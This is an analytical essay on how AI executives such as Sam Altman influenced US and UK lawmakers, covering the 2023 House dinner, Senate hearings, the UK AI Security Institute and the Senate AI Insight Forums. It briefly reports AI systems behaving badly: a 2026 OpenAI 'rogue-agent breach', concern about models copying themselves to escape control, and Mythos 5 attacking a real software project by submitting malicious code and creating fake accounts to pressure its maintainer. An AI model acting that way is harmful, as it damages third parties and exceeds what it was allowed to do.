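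The phrase was less useful as a guide to the risks. Blumenthal had quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested he might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs, and said GPT-4 was a tool that people had a great deal of control over. Marcus then told the senators that he did not believe employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not said what was. Altman said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus's remark.

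Later in the hearing, Altman recommended testing whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's control. He also told Fox News that an AI that could design new pathogens or hack into computers would be "scary". The tool metaphor fits an AI that helps someone make a pathogen better than it fits a system that might copy itself and escape. Marcus mentioned Auto-GPT, software that outsiders had recently built to let OpenAI's models use the internet and write code with little supervision. Khanna mentioned none of this when he described the dinner. By 2026, OpenAI had suffered what The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* called a "rogue-agent breach".

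### Private meetings and trust in Altman

Two senators at the hearing gave the clearest signs that private briefings had influenced them, though more about Altman's character than about AI. Blumenthal told Altman that, having talked to him privately, he agreed Altman cared "deeply and intensely" about the dangers of more powerful AI. He had earlier thanked Altman and IBM's witness for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do." Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, recalled that Altman had struck him as "a bit of a unicorn" in an earlier conversation, and said he believed in Altman's values because of their talks.

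An official who has decided over dinner that an executive is sincere is likely to forget the company's own interests when judging its other claims.

The senators had some grounds for trusting Altman. He raised risks unprompted, asked for rules and testified that he had no equity in OpenAI. Even Marcus, sitting next to him, said that his sincerity was "very apparent physically". But a sincere executive can still be wrong, change his mind or lose control of the company. Marcus had raised this problem in his opening statement, observing that OpenAI had promised to work free from the need for financial return but was largely beholden to Microsoft seven years later.

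### The argument over who should teach Congress

Critics objected more to Altman's role as Congress's teacher than to what he had said. Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor who studies discrimination by search engines, told CNBC (2023) that the members at the dinner seemed "deeply influenced to appreciate his product", which she did not think was a fair way to weigh the facts. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was surprised by the members' praise, though she accepted that they might just be trying to understand a new market. In comments on the institute's website, she attributed the friendly tone of the Senate hearing to the success of intimate events such as the dinner. She also thought executives benefited from the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress, because this idea moves responsibility from elected officials to the industry.

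Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, was concerned about Altman's interests. "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder," she told The New York Times. The licences and tests he proposed could favour established companies like his own, which can afford to comply. Altman acknowledged this danger, telling senators that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that rules should leave room for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers. That would have protected small companies working on weaker models, but a newcomer trying to build a model as powerful as OpenAI's would still have needed a licence.

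Hawley was one of the few politicians to express doubts. He said it was nice of Altman to testify, but that Congress should not be "too laudatory of his company just yet". He also distrusted the agency Altman wanted, because he thought regulators usually end up controlled by the companies they are supposed to watch. He preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies.

Lieu and Eshoo defended the dinner as a first lesson. Lieu said he wanted to "educate members", and Eshoo told CNBC, "You have to understand something before you can accept or reject it." OpenAI made a similar case. The company told The New York Times that it hoped to close the knowledge gap between Silicon Valley and Washington, and Anna Makanju, its head of public policy, said OpenAI did not want AI to repeat the course of earlier technological revolutions.

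The defenders are right that Congress had to learn about AI from somebody, and few people knew more about ChatGPT than Altman. His knowledge was a reason to ask him how the product works, but a much weaker reason to ask him how the law should treat it. He discussed both at the dinner, and at the hearing John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Ravit Dotan, an AI ethics researcher who also worked for a start-up, told CNBC that lawmakers should listen to large technology companies without letting them dominate the conversation.

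### Who else was briefing members

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to CNBC that Congress had started with the companies when it could have "asked them last". She feared that members were now "primed" by what industry leaders had told them. Her complaint overlooks the House's earlier sessions with academics. McCarthy had taken members to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for an AI course the year before, and in April 2023 House leaders had two MIT professors, Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry, brief all members (Goba, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Altman set to visit Congress*). About a dozen senators also heard from Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, in early May.

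Altman may still have made the stronger impression. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, told Goba that all he had taken from the MIT session was a good account of how complex AI processing is. Nobody quoted from the dinner sounded so unimpressed. Two sets of remarks to reporters are slight evidence, but they suggest that an executive can influence lawmakers more than academics do, even when lawmakers hear from both. Altman had the advantage of being able to show a famous product and speak for the company that made it.

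Critics had a larger role at the Senate hearing than at the dinner. Marcus testified, as did a witness from IBM who opposed the new agency that Altman proposed. Blumenthal also added ten documents to the record, including submissions from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the consumer group Public Knowledge and a member of the union at Google's parent company. Published accounts of the dinner mention no speaker on AI other than Altman.

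### Whether the dinner changed minds

Nobody surveyed the guests about AI before the dinner, so no one can say how many changed their minds. A person in the room told CNN that most of those present acknowledged the need for regulation, but the hosts already supported action. Johnson had spoken of "urgent calls for Congress to engage", and Lieu's resolution had asked for regulation months earlier. A survey before and after the dinner would have been better if it also covered members who did not attend, because those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

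There is stronger evidence that Khanna took at least some ideas from Altman. He repeated Altman's phrases almost word for word on Monday night, before Altman used them at the hearing, and said where he had heard them, so the words came from the dinner. He may already have held the same opinion, since he represented Silicon Valley and had talked with Altman on other occasions.

The dinner may have done more to secure Altman's access to Congress than to change anyone's opinion. Johnson became Speaker that October, and Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to meet US House Speaker Mike Johnson* (2024) reported that Altman was due to meet him at the Capitol the following January. Semafor reported that Altman was visiting him again in June 2026. A Speaker has good reason to meet the head of OpenAI anyway, but Altman and Johnson already knew each other.

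### No licensing law

Congress did not create the licensing agency Altman recommended. In May 2023, experts and congressional staff told Goba that AI legislation could pass within six months to a year. Schumer held closed forums on AI that autumn, but no such law followed. In February 2026, Obernolte was still arguing that a bipartisan AI law would show the public that Congress was "on the job", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Obernolte* (2026).

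This makes the charge of regulatory capture difficult to prove. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to show that policy had moved away from the public interest and towards the industry. Altman failed if he wanted licensing to keep out competitors, and succeeded if he wanted to appear cooperative while Congress did nothing, but Congress was unlikely to act anyway. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) describes a Congress that has also repeatedly stalled on privacy and social media, and faces heavy lobbying over AI.

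### Altman's testimony in May 2025

Altman next testified before Congress on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China. In 2023 he had told Kennedy that he would create an agency to license powerful AI, and that models should pass specific safety tests before release. At the 2025 hearing he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press, and he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

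Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the four witnesses whether the industry needed the government's standards institute to help develop standards. The other three, including Microsoft's Smith, said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that he had mentioned AI safety dozens of times in 2023 but that the subject was absent from his new testimony. He still presented OpenAI as exceptional. In 2023 he had called it "an unusual company", and in *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) he wrote that it "is not a normal company and never will be."

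When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of its going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works" (Tech Brew, 2025). He had voiced some of this concern in 2023, when he warned senators that a badly designed agency could slow American companies and let China move ahead. Issa had heard something similar at the dinner.

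It does not fully explain the change, however. In 2023 Altman had said that licences were unnecessary for the models of the day but would be needed as AI approached AGI. Models had become much more capable by 2025, so by his own reasoning the case for licences should have grown stronger. There was also a new administration in power, which wanted to build quickly.

Meredith Broussard, a data journalism professor at New York University, had warned of something like this in 2023, when she told CNBC that Facebook had for years said it was ready for regulation and then lobbied for the opposite. Altman's change of position fits her warning, but it would also fit an honest change of mind. His original request carried little risk for OpenAI because Congress was nowhere near passing a licensing law, so it was poor evidence of what the company would support once a law seemed likely.

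The Senate had published Altman's earlier testimony, so senators could have quoted it to him in 2025, but few seem to have done so. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI*, reported that he faced little pushback over his changed position. By 2026, according to The Next Web, he was asking Congress to fund testing of AI models without giving the government power to block them.

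### Khanna in 2026

Khanna, too, had taken a very different position by then. In late September 2026 he announced a bill that included a temporary ban on recursive AI, meaning systems that improve themselves or build their own successors. *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that he said people must take the risk of "civilizational extinction" seriously. Two days later, *Ro Khanna Says You Can’t Trust Tech Billionaires* (Bolt, 2026) reported his view that Americans could not rely on tech billionaires to keep them safe or protect their jobs. Common Dreams is a progressive outlet, and Bolt was defending President Trump's approach to AI against Khanna on a conservative website, but they agree about Khanna's position.

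In 2023 Khanna had praised Altman for reducing the hype and passed on his assurance that AI would not displace people's jobs. Neither report explains when or why Khanna changed his mind. AI had advanced a great deal in those three years, and OpenAI had stopped asking for the licences Altman once recommended.

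## The British prime minister's meeting with three laboratory heads, May 2023

On 24 May 2023, nine days after the House dinner, Sam Altman met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at 10 Downing Street, along with Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic. The meeting was closed to the press, but the government published a joint statement the same day. By early November, Sunak had hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up a government body to test advanced models. The government had started on some of this before the meeting, so the executives' influence there cannot explain all of it.

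### British policy before the meeting

Eight weeks earlier, on 29 March, the UK government had set out its plans in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It did not intend to pass new laws at first. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, wrote in the foreword that legislating too early could place "undue burdens on businesses". Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, including fairness and accountability, to AI in their own sectors, and there would be no new AI regulator.

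In the white paper, ministers wrote mostly about ordinary risks, such as harm to people's health, loss of privacy, and discrimination. But they also planned a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including high-impact, low-probability ones such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies such risks, quoted the passage with approval in its published response and said it looked forward to advising the government on the new team's work.

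A passage in a departmental paper shows that Sunak's government already considered existential risk worth monitoring two months before the meeting, though it does not prove that Sunak himself had thought about the subject.

Companies had also influenced the white paper, mostly in favour of light and predictable rules. Ministers reported that industry had praised their approach and that businesses found the existing patchwork of laws uncertain. The government had heard a lot from industry by May, but nothing in these passages suggests that industry had warned ministers about extinction.

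In April the government had also announced an initial £100 million for a team of experts called the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that underlie products like ChatGPT. At first the taskforce was supposed to help Britain build and use these models as well as make them safe.

### The joint statement

According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), which contains the joint statement, Sunak and the executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats." Chloe Smith, then science secretary, also attended. The phrase "existential threats" attracted the most attention. The technology site Silicon UK headlined its report *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*.

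The statement does not specify who brought up existential threats, how likely anyone thought they were, or whether Sunak agreed. It also announced no policy change. Sunak defended the white paper's approach as deliberately "agile", and the executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce. They also discussed voluntary safety measures their companies were considering.

In 2025, Time magazine published an account of the meeting from two people with knowledge of it. They recalled that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning the conversation from economic opportunities to risks. He wanted to know why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If this account is right, Sunak was already worried when the meeting began and raised the subject himself.

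The dates do not quite fit, however. The declaration, a one-sentence statement from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or the two people may have conflated this meeting with a later conversation.

Soon after the declaration appeared, Sunak briefly described the meeting to reporters. He said that people would be concerned by such warnings, and that he had met the companies' heads the week before to discuss what "guardrails" were needed. As prime minister, he had an obvious reason to present himself as the one making demands, but he had also called for guardrails several days before the meeting, on his way to the G7 summit in Japan.

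British departments also publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Each entry typically gives only the date, the guests' names and a few words about the purpose. A researcher can use the lists to count the companies and academics a minister met, but not to find out what anyone said.

### What changed between June and November

Two weeks after the meeting, the government announced that Britain would hold the first major international summit on AI safety. The announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, invited countries, technology companies and researchers to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. The taskforce then concentrated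 on safety research.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered in late October, Sunak (2023) called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology but spent much of the speech on its dangers. He also announced an AI Safety Institute, which replaced the taskforce in November and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's consultation response, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, describes the institute as the first government-backed organisation of its kind in the world.

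This was a substantial shift in the government's attention. In the white paper, ministers had promised to focus on how people used AI "rather than the technology itself". By autumn they had a body whose job was to examine the most capable models before anyone had decided what to use them for. Their position on legislation had hardly changed. Companies gave access to their models voluntarily, and the government still had no plans for an early law requiring it.

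### Other reasons for the change

Sunak's government heard several public warnings about AI that spring, from people with different interests.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 29 March | The white paper mentions existential risk from AGI |
| 13 April | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warns in the Financial Times of a race to "God-like AI" |
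| 24 April | The government announces £100 million for the taskforce |
| 1 May | The New York Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has left Google and is warning of its dangers |
| 24 May | Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on the risk of extinction |
| 7 June | The government announces the summit |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as chair of the taskforce |

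The extinction statement is the most direct rival explanation for the summit. The government's announcement of the summit referred to the warning dozens of leading experts had given the previous week. But Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the statement, so it was not entirely independent of the companies. Two eminent academics who did not work for a frontier developer, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also signed.

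Hinton's departure from Google may have been especially persuasive. He had given up his job and said he wanted to speak freely, so officials had less reason to suspect that he was promoting a product. The open letter calling for a pause had a more mixed group of signatories, including Bengio but also Elon Musk, who was starting his own AI company.

Advisers also mattered. Matt Clifford, who ran an investment company for start-ups and chaired the government's research agency ARIA, advised on the taskforce. By late summer he and Jonathan Black, a former senior official, were preparing the summit as the prime minister's representatives, according to an announcement by Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site that hosted it. Clifford and Hogarth did not work for the three companies, but both had made careers out of investing in technology. Hogarth's appointment came after the Downing Street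 meeting, so it cannot explain what Sunak thought that day. Hogarth's April article shows that he was already alarmed about AI when the government chose him as chair.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent London think tank, told the science department in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* that heightened concern about risks from AI to society as a whole was one of the major developments since March.

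There were so many warnings in those ten weeks that nobody can isolate the effect of one meeting. The word "existential" is also poor evidence of the executives' influence, because the government had already used it in March. The meeting may have made Sunak more confident or prompted him to act sooner, but the evidence that it changed his mind is weak.

The meeting probably had more effect on the companies. Time's two sources recalled that Sunak got all three executives to agree to let the government test their models before release, a commitment no academic or adviser could have made. Their account fits his announcement on 12 June.

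### Testers of the government's own

The government paid for researchers who could test what the companies told it, which suggests that company briefings had not simply crowded out independent knowledge in Britain. Sunak explained in his October speech that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that Britain should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

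The government had announced the £100 million a month before the three executives visited, so they do not deserve the credit for it. After their visit, Sunak kept the taskforce and gave it a more sceptical role than its original one, rather than turning it into a forum for companies.

The resulting body, AISI, has also made findings that were embarrassing for a company. In July 2026, it discovered that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. That October, AISI published an investigation of the model's behaviour and described its work to fix its own security (AISI, 2026). British officials could therefore learn about Mythos 5 from people who had tested it and were not selling it.

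Critics have a better case if they argue that companies influenced which risks the government cared about. Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that large technology companies dominated the event and that it neglected the people most affected by AI. Their concerns, such as unfair dismissal by algorithm and wrongful identification by police, had been closer to the centre of the white paper. When the government renamed AISI in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

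This could be a subtler form of crowding out, in which a government hires its own experts but has them study the dangers that companies talk about. AISI also recruited senior staff from the companies, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, so it probably shares some of their outlook. But academics such as Hinton and Bengio were warning about the same extreme risks, and the government could have chosen this focus after listening only to them. The 2025 decision also came from a different government. The critics would need evidence beyond the timing that ministers dropped work on ordinary harms because of what companies told them.

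### The model that AISI did not get

AISI still relied on companies to give it unreleased models voluntarily (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In Anthropic's case, this weakness was mostly theoretical for three years but became practical in September 2026.

On 1 September, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use and had extra safeguards to block certain dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 had fewer restrictions, and only approved organisations could use it. Eight days later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing, though it had given access to similar American organisations.

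ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April, and Quartz reported that it had also helped look for ways around Mythos 5's safeguards before its launch. AISI's staff could presumably use Fable 5.1 once it was public, but the model's safeguards would interfere with the tests that matter most to a security institute.

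Anthropic did not publicly explain why it excluded AISI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked the decision to AISI's July findings about Mythos 5. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted by Stan, said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

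On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three more models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released on 22 September. The White House request is a likelier explanation than retaliation, because OpenAI had no reason to punish AISI for embarrassing Anthropic.

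Anthropic had also recently seen what could happen if it displeased the US government. In June, the government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The official told Politico that the policy had been for the US to review "every new frontier model that comes out" first. This is hard to reconcile with the Cabinet Office's statement to ITPro earlier in September that AISI had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. Both statements could be true if American officials tested Astra first. The policy may also have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

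British officials told the Financial Times that the missing test might be part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced AI. If Anthropic was following a request from its own government, the missing test would reveal little about whether Mythos 5.1 was safe, and Milgrom's rule of assuming the worst about withheld evidence would have misled British officials.

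The restriction may not have lasted long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, so that American developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). By early December, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten AISI's most difficult simulated computer network yet in the institute's tests (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026). Britain had built the expertise to check AI companies' claims, but for several weeks that autumn, its ability to test a new American model depended on the White House as well as the company.

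## The Senate's closed AI forums, autumn 2023

Between September and December 2023, 169 people discussed AI with US senators in nine closed meetings, which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called AI Insight Forums. He hosted them with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Unlike the House members who heard from one company at their dinner with Altman that May, the senators heard from rival companies, unions, academics and civil rights groups. The four hosts later published their recommendations, which readers can compare with what the speakers asked for.

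### Why Schumer wanted more than hearings

Schumer announced the forums in June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript (CSIS 2023), he complained that senators at a hearing each ask questions for five minutes on different issues. By the time Congress acted that way, he said, AI would "have evolved into something new." He wanted people with opposing views to argue around a table and do "years of work in a matter of months."

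Committees would still write the laws and hold hearings. Senators had attended three briefings on AI that summer, one of them classified. The hosts, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later said they wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom talked to each other.

### The first forum

The first forum, on 13 September, had 22 main speakers, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). The official list has 31 names, apparently because it includes colleagues who came with the speakers. Altman attended, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The other guests included the heads of three unions and several civil rights leaders. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies algorithmic bias, was the only academic.

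Each speaker had three minutes on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. More than 60 senators attended. They could submit questions in writing but not ask them aloud.

*Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reports an attendee's account of the main disagreements. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, opposed the licences that Microsoft and other companies favoured. IBM preferred rules for particular risky uses of AI. Zuckerberg raised the question of open models, which anyone can download and run. Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, talked about existential risk, while Raji tried to draw attention to harm that AI was already doing. There was broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems.

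The executives' advice largely matched their companies' interests, as Confino (2023) pointed out in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*. Zuckerberg praised open models two months after Meta had released one. He may still have been right, but a senator who heard him and Krishna on the same day could more easily see what each company stood to gain.

Schumer also asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The question was so broad that nobody gave anything up by agreeing. Supporters and opponents of licences could both say yes, as could an executive who wanted one very weak rule. Schumer still treated the answer as a mandate and reminded speakers of it at the second forum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who was there, thought this moved the discussion on to which rules were needed.

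Two senators said the forums had differed from what they expected. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told reporters she had expected the first to be "a nothingburger" but had learned a lot. In late November, Young said he was "a little surprised" by how little people disagreed about the government's role. Both were recalling their earlier expectations, and Lummis did not say in her remark what she had learned. Young's remark is more informative because it suggests he came to see regulation as less divisive than he had thought.

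### The dispute over closed doors

*Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Josh Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He could not see why the Senate would invite "the biggest monopolists in the world" to give Congress tips and then shut out the public. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but objected that the Senate had barred the press and that her colleagues just sat there without asking questions.

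Sarah West of the AI Now Institute estimated the combined wealth of the people in the room at $550 billion, and found it hard to imagine such a group representing the broader public. Raji thought the organisers had taken a lot of care to make the conversation "as balanced as it could be", but that it was still unclear which voices senators would listen to.

Schumer answered that the subject was highly technical and Congress needed to hear from experts. He compared the forums to the process behind the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $280 billion, much of it to support the American semiconductor industry. This comparison does not answer the critics' objection, because a government and chip companies both want subsidized factories built, even if they disagree about the price, while AI companies may not want safety rules at all.

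In VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*, Young defended the format as a way for senators to explore issues in depth while committees stayed in charge of legislation. Privacy can also make people more candid, but there is little sign that it did at the first forum. Musk and Pichai repeated their general views to reporters outside, and Tech Brew (2023) quoted from a script of Zuckerberg's remarks released after the meeting. Attendees' accounts to reporters contain nothing an executive could not have said in public, although attendees would presumably not have repeated anything confidential.

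### Who took part

The official lists contain 174 places, filled by 169 people, five of whom attended twice. The table sorts every place by the employer listed. Companies include consultancies and law firms, and civil society includes professional bodies, non-profit laboratories and policy institutes, even those based at universities.

| Type of participant | First forum | Other eight forums | All nine |
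|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 46 | 62 |
| Business associations | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Investors | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Universities | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Unions | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Civil society and think tanks | 8 | 47 | 55 |
| Public officials, former officials and individuals | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 31 | 143 | 174 |

Companies, their associations and investors had 61% of the places at the first forum, 40% at the other eight and 44% overall. Published counts are similar. Miller put tech companies' share of the first forum at around 60%, and counted 44 industry participants among the 108 at the first six.

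Some of these labels are debatable. Schmidt counts as civil society because he came as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit he co-founded with Ylli Bajraktari. Counting the four places he and Bajraktari filled as business would raise the overall business share to 46%. But most of the companies were not frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had eight places between them, fewer than the unions.

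Speakers at the first forum also reached about ten times as many senators as Yoshua Bengio did at the eighth, on long-term risks. Miller lists only two senators besides the four hosts at the eighth, and only five at the ninth, on national security. However, congressional staff, who do much of the work of drafting laws, crowded into the eighth.

Schumer's office published written statements for 140 of the 143 speaker places at the later forums, but none for the first forum, which had the largest audience and the highest share of business speakers.

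### Rivals in the same room

The forums gave critics a chance to challenge a company in front of senators, which nobody is known to have done at Altman's dinner. At the fifth forum, on elections, Adobe's Andy Parsons came to discuss labelling AI-generated content. Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights group, raised a news report that Adobe had been selling AI-generated images of the Israel-Gaza conflict. Adobe had labelled the images as synthetic, but Eisenstat told Miller that a label does not prevent all the harm once people spread an image online.

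At the fourth forum, Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, reportedly described how his software had helped Ukraine identify Russian soldiers and had been used to track down child predators. A labour leader replied with uses he had left out, saying that people had also used facial recognition to watch workers and unmask protesters.

Milgrom and Roberts's result suggests that this works best when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. IBM had a reason to contradict companies that wanted licences, but hardly any company had a reason to argue against public money for AI. At the ninth forum, most of the technology executives asked for more public money. Matthew Biggs, who leads a union of engineers and other technical workers, objected that they were talking about "billions and billions of taxpayer dollars" and called for strict oversight. He was the only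 union representative among the 21 participants.

Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking all 17 participants for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AGI would cause a catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the open letter calling for a pause, told Miller that several people answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. Senators could compare the answers because they heard them side by side, but they could not tell whether money had shaped the beliefs or whether people who saw no danger were more willing to invest in AI. Not all owners of AI companies deny the danger. Musk, who had just started one, told reporters after the first forum that there was "some chance" AI would kill everyone.

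Hearing two speakers disagree is also less useful if listeners cannot question them. At the Senate hearing in May, Altman named his worst fear only after Gary Marcus prompted him. At the first forum, a senator who wanted to know why Krishna opposed licences could not ask him aloud and had to rely on Schumer or Rounds to do so.

Time was short even at the smaller forums. The fourth lasted two hours and had 16 participants, which left seven and a half minutes for each. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity in technology, heard representatives of financial companies describe the benefits of AI in banking. She told Miller that bank algorithms are not as fair as they should be. She also said she had not had time to raise her hand again and pursue the point.

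### What the senators put in their roadmap

On 15 May 2024, the four hosts published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page roadmap for the Senate's committees. Its most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence AI research and development. On regulation, they mostly asked committees to "consider" or "explore" ideas. IAPP's *Unfurling the Senate's roadmap for AI* counted 32 uses of the word "legislation" but found that the senators rarely called explicitly for guardrails.

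| Idea | Who had argued for it | What the senators did |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for research | A public commission in 2021; participants in the second forum | Endorsed it |
| Easier government purchasing of AI | Technology companies at the ninth forum | Supported it for systems that meet testing standards |
| A national privacy law | Civil society groups at the sixth forum, with some company support | Supported it |
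| Consulting workers about AI | Unions at the third forum | Encouraged it |
| Rights over one's own voice and likeness | The actors' union; film studios wanted stronger protection for free speech | Asked committees to consider it, consistent with the First Amendment |
| Licences for powerful models | OpenAI and Microsoft; IBM was opposed | Left it out |
| Rules based on what a model can do | Altman in May 2023, probably among others | Asked committees to consider it |

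The $32 billion figure has the clearest history. Just after the first forum, Schumer mentioned that "one person" had asked for that sum (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). The figure came from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the law firm DLA Piper's *AI experts, Schumer call for robust, sustained federal investment*). Schumer did not name the speaker, but Schmidt is the obvious candidate because he chaired that commission and was at the forum. Bajraktari spoke at the second forum six weeks later, and Schumer reported afterwards that participants wanted "at a minimum $32 billion" (Axios' *Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding* (2023)).

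The spending proposal was more than a company idea. Congress had created the commission that proposed the spending, then ignored its recommendation, according to The Washington Times (2024). The hosts recorded that everyone at the second forum supported the proposal, including a union official and the head of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The forums seem to have revived an old proposal that a former technology executive had championed and that few people in the room had reason to oppose.

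Other ideas are harder to trace. The hosts' summaries of the forums attribute views to "some participants" without naming them. For example, the senators asked for a way to decide when an AI system is powerful enough that the government should classify it as secret, but did not say who suggested this. The written statements could show who proposed an idea in writing, but not whose argument persuaded the senators. Privacy and likeness bills also existed before the forums discussed them, so senators may have taken those ideas from colleagues.

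### The critics' alternative

Industry groups mostly welcomed the roadmap. Victoria Espinel, who heads a software trade group, praised its "welcome focus on promoting innovation" (Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024)). Several people who had spoken at the forums were much less happy, according to reactions collected in Miller and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (2024). Venkatasubramanian said that "participant after participant" had asked for broad research into how AI and society affect each other, but that the senators had chosen narrow technical projects. Damon Hewitt, a civil rights lawyer who spoke at the fifth forum, compared the roadmap to a treadmill.

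On 20 May, the privacy group EPIC and 52 other organisations and individuals released a "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). They argued that an industry-driven process had predictably led to an industry-friendly result, and said 41% of participants were affiliated with the tech industry. They wanted enforceable laws in eleven areas, including racial justice, labour, competition and climate change, and linked to 206 sources of evidence. They proposed that lawmakers begin with civil society and give real power to the communities AI affects most.

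The critics were right that the senators were more definite about money than about rules. But they exaggerated when they claimed that the senators had entirely left out the environment and the concentration of power in large technology companies. The senators asked committees to deal with AI's rising demand for energy, though mainly to keep costs down and stay ahead of China. They also supported a study of whether companies of all sizes could compete.

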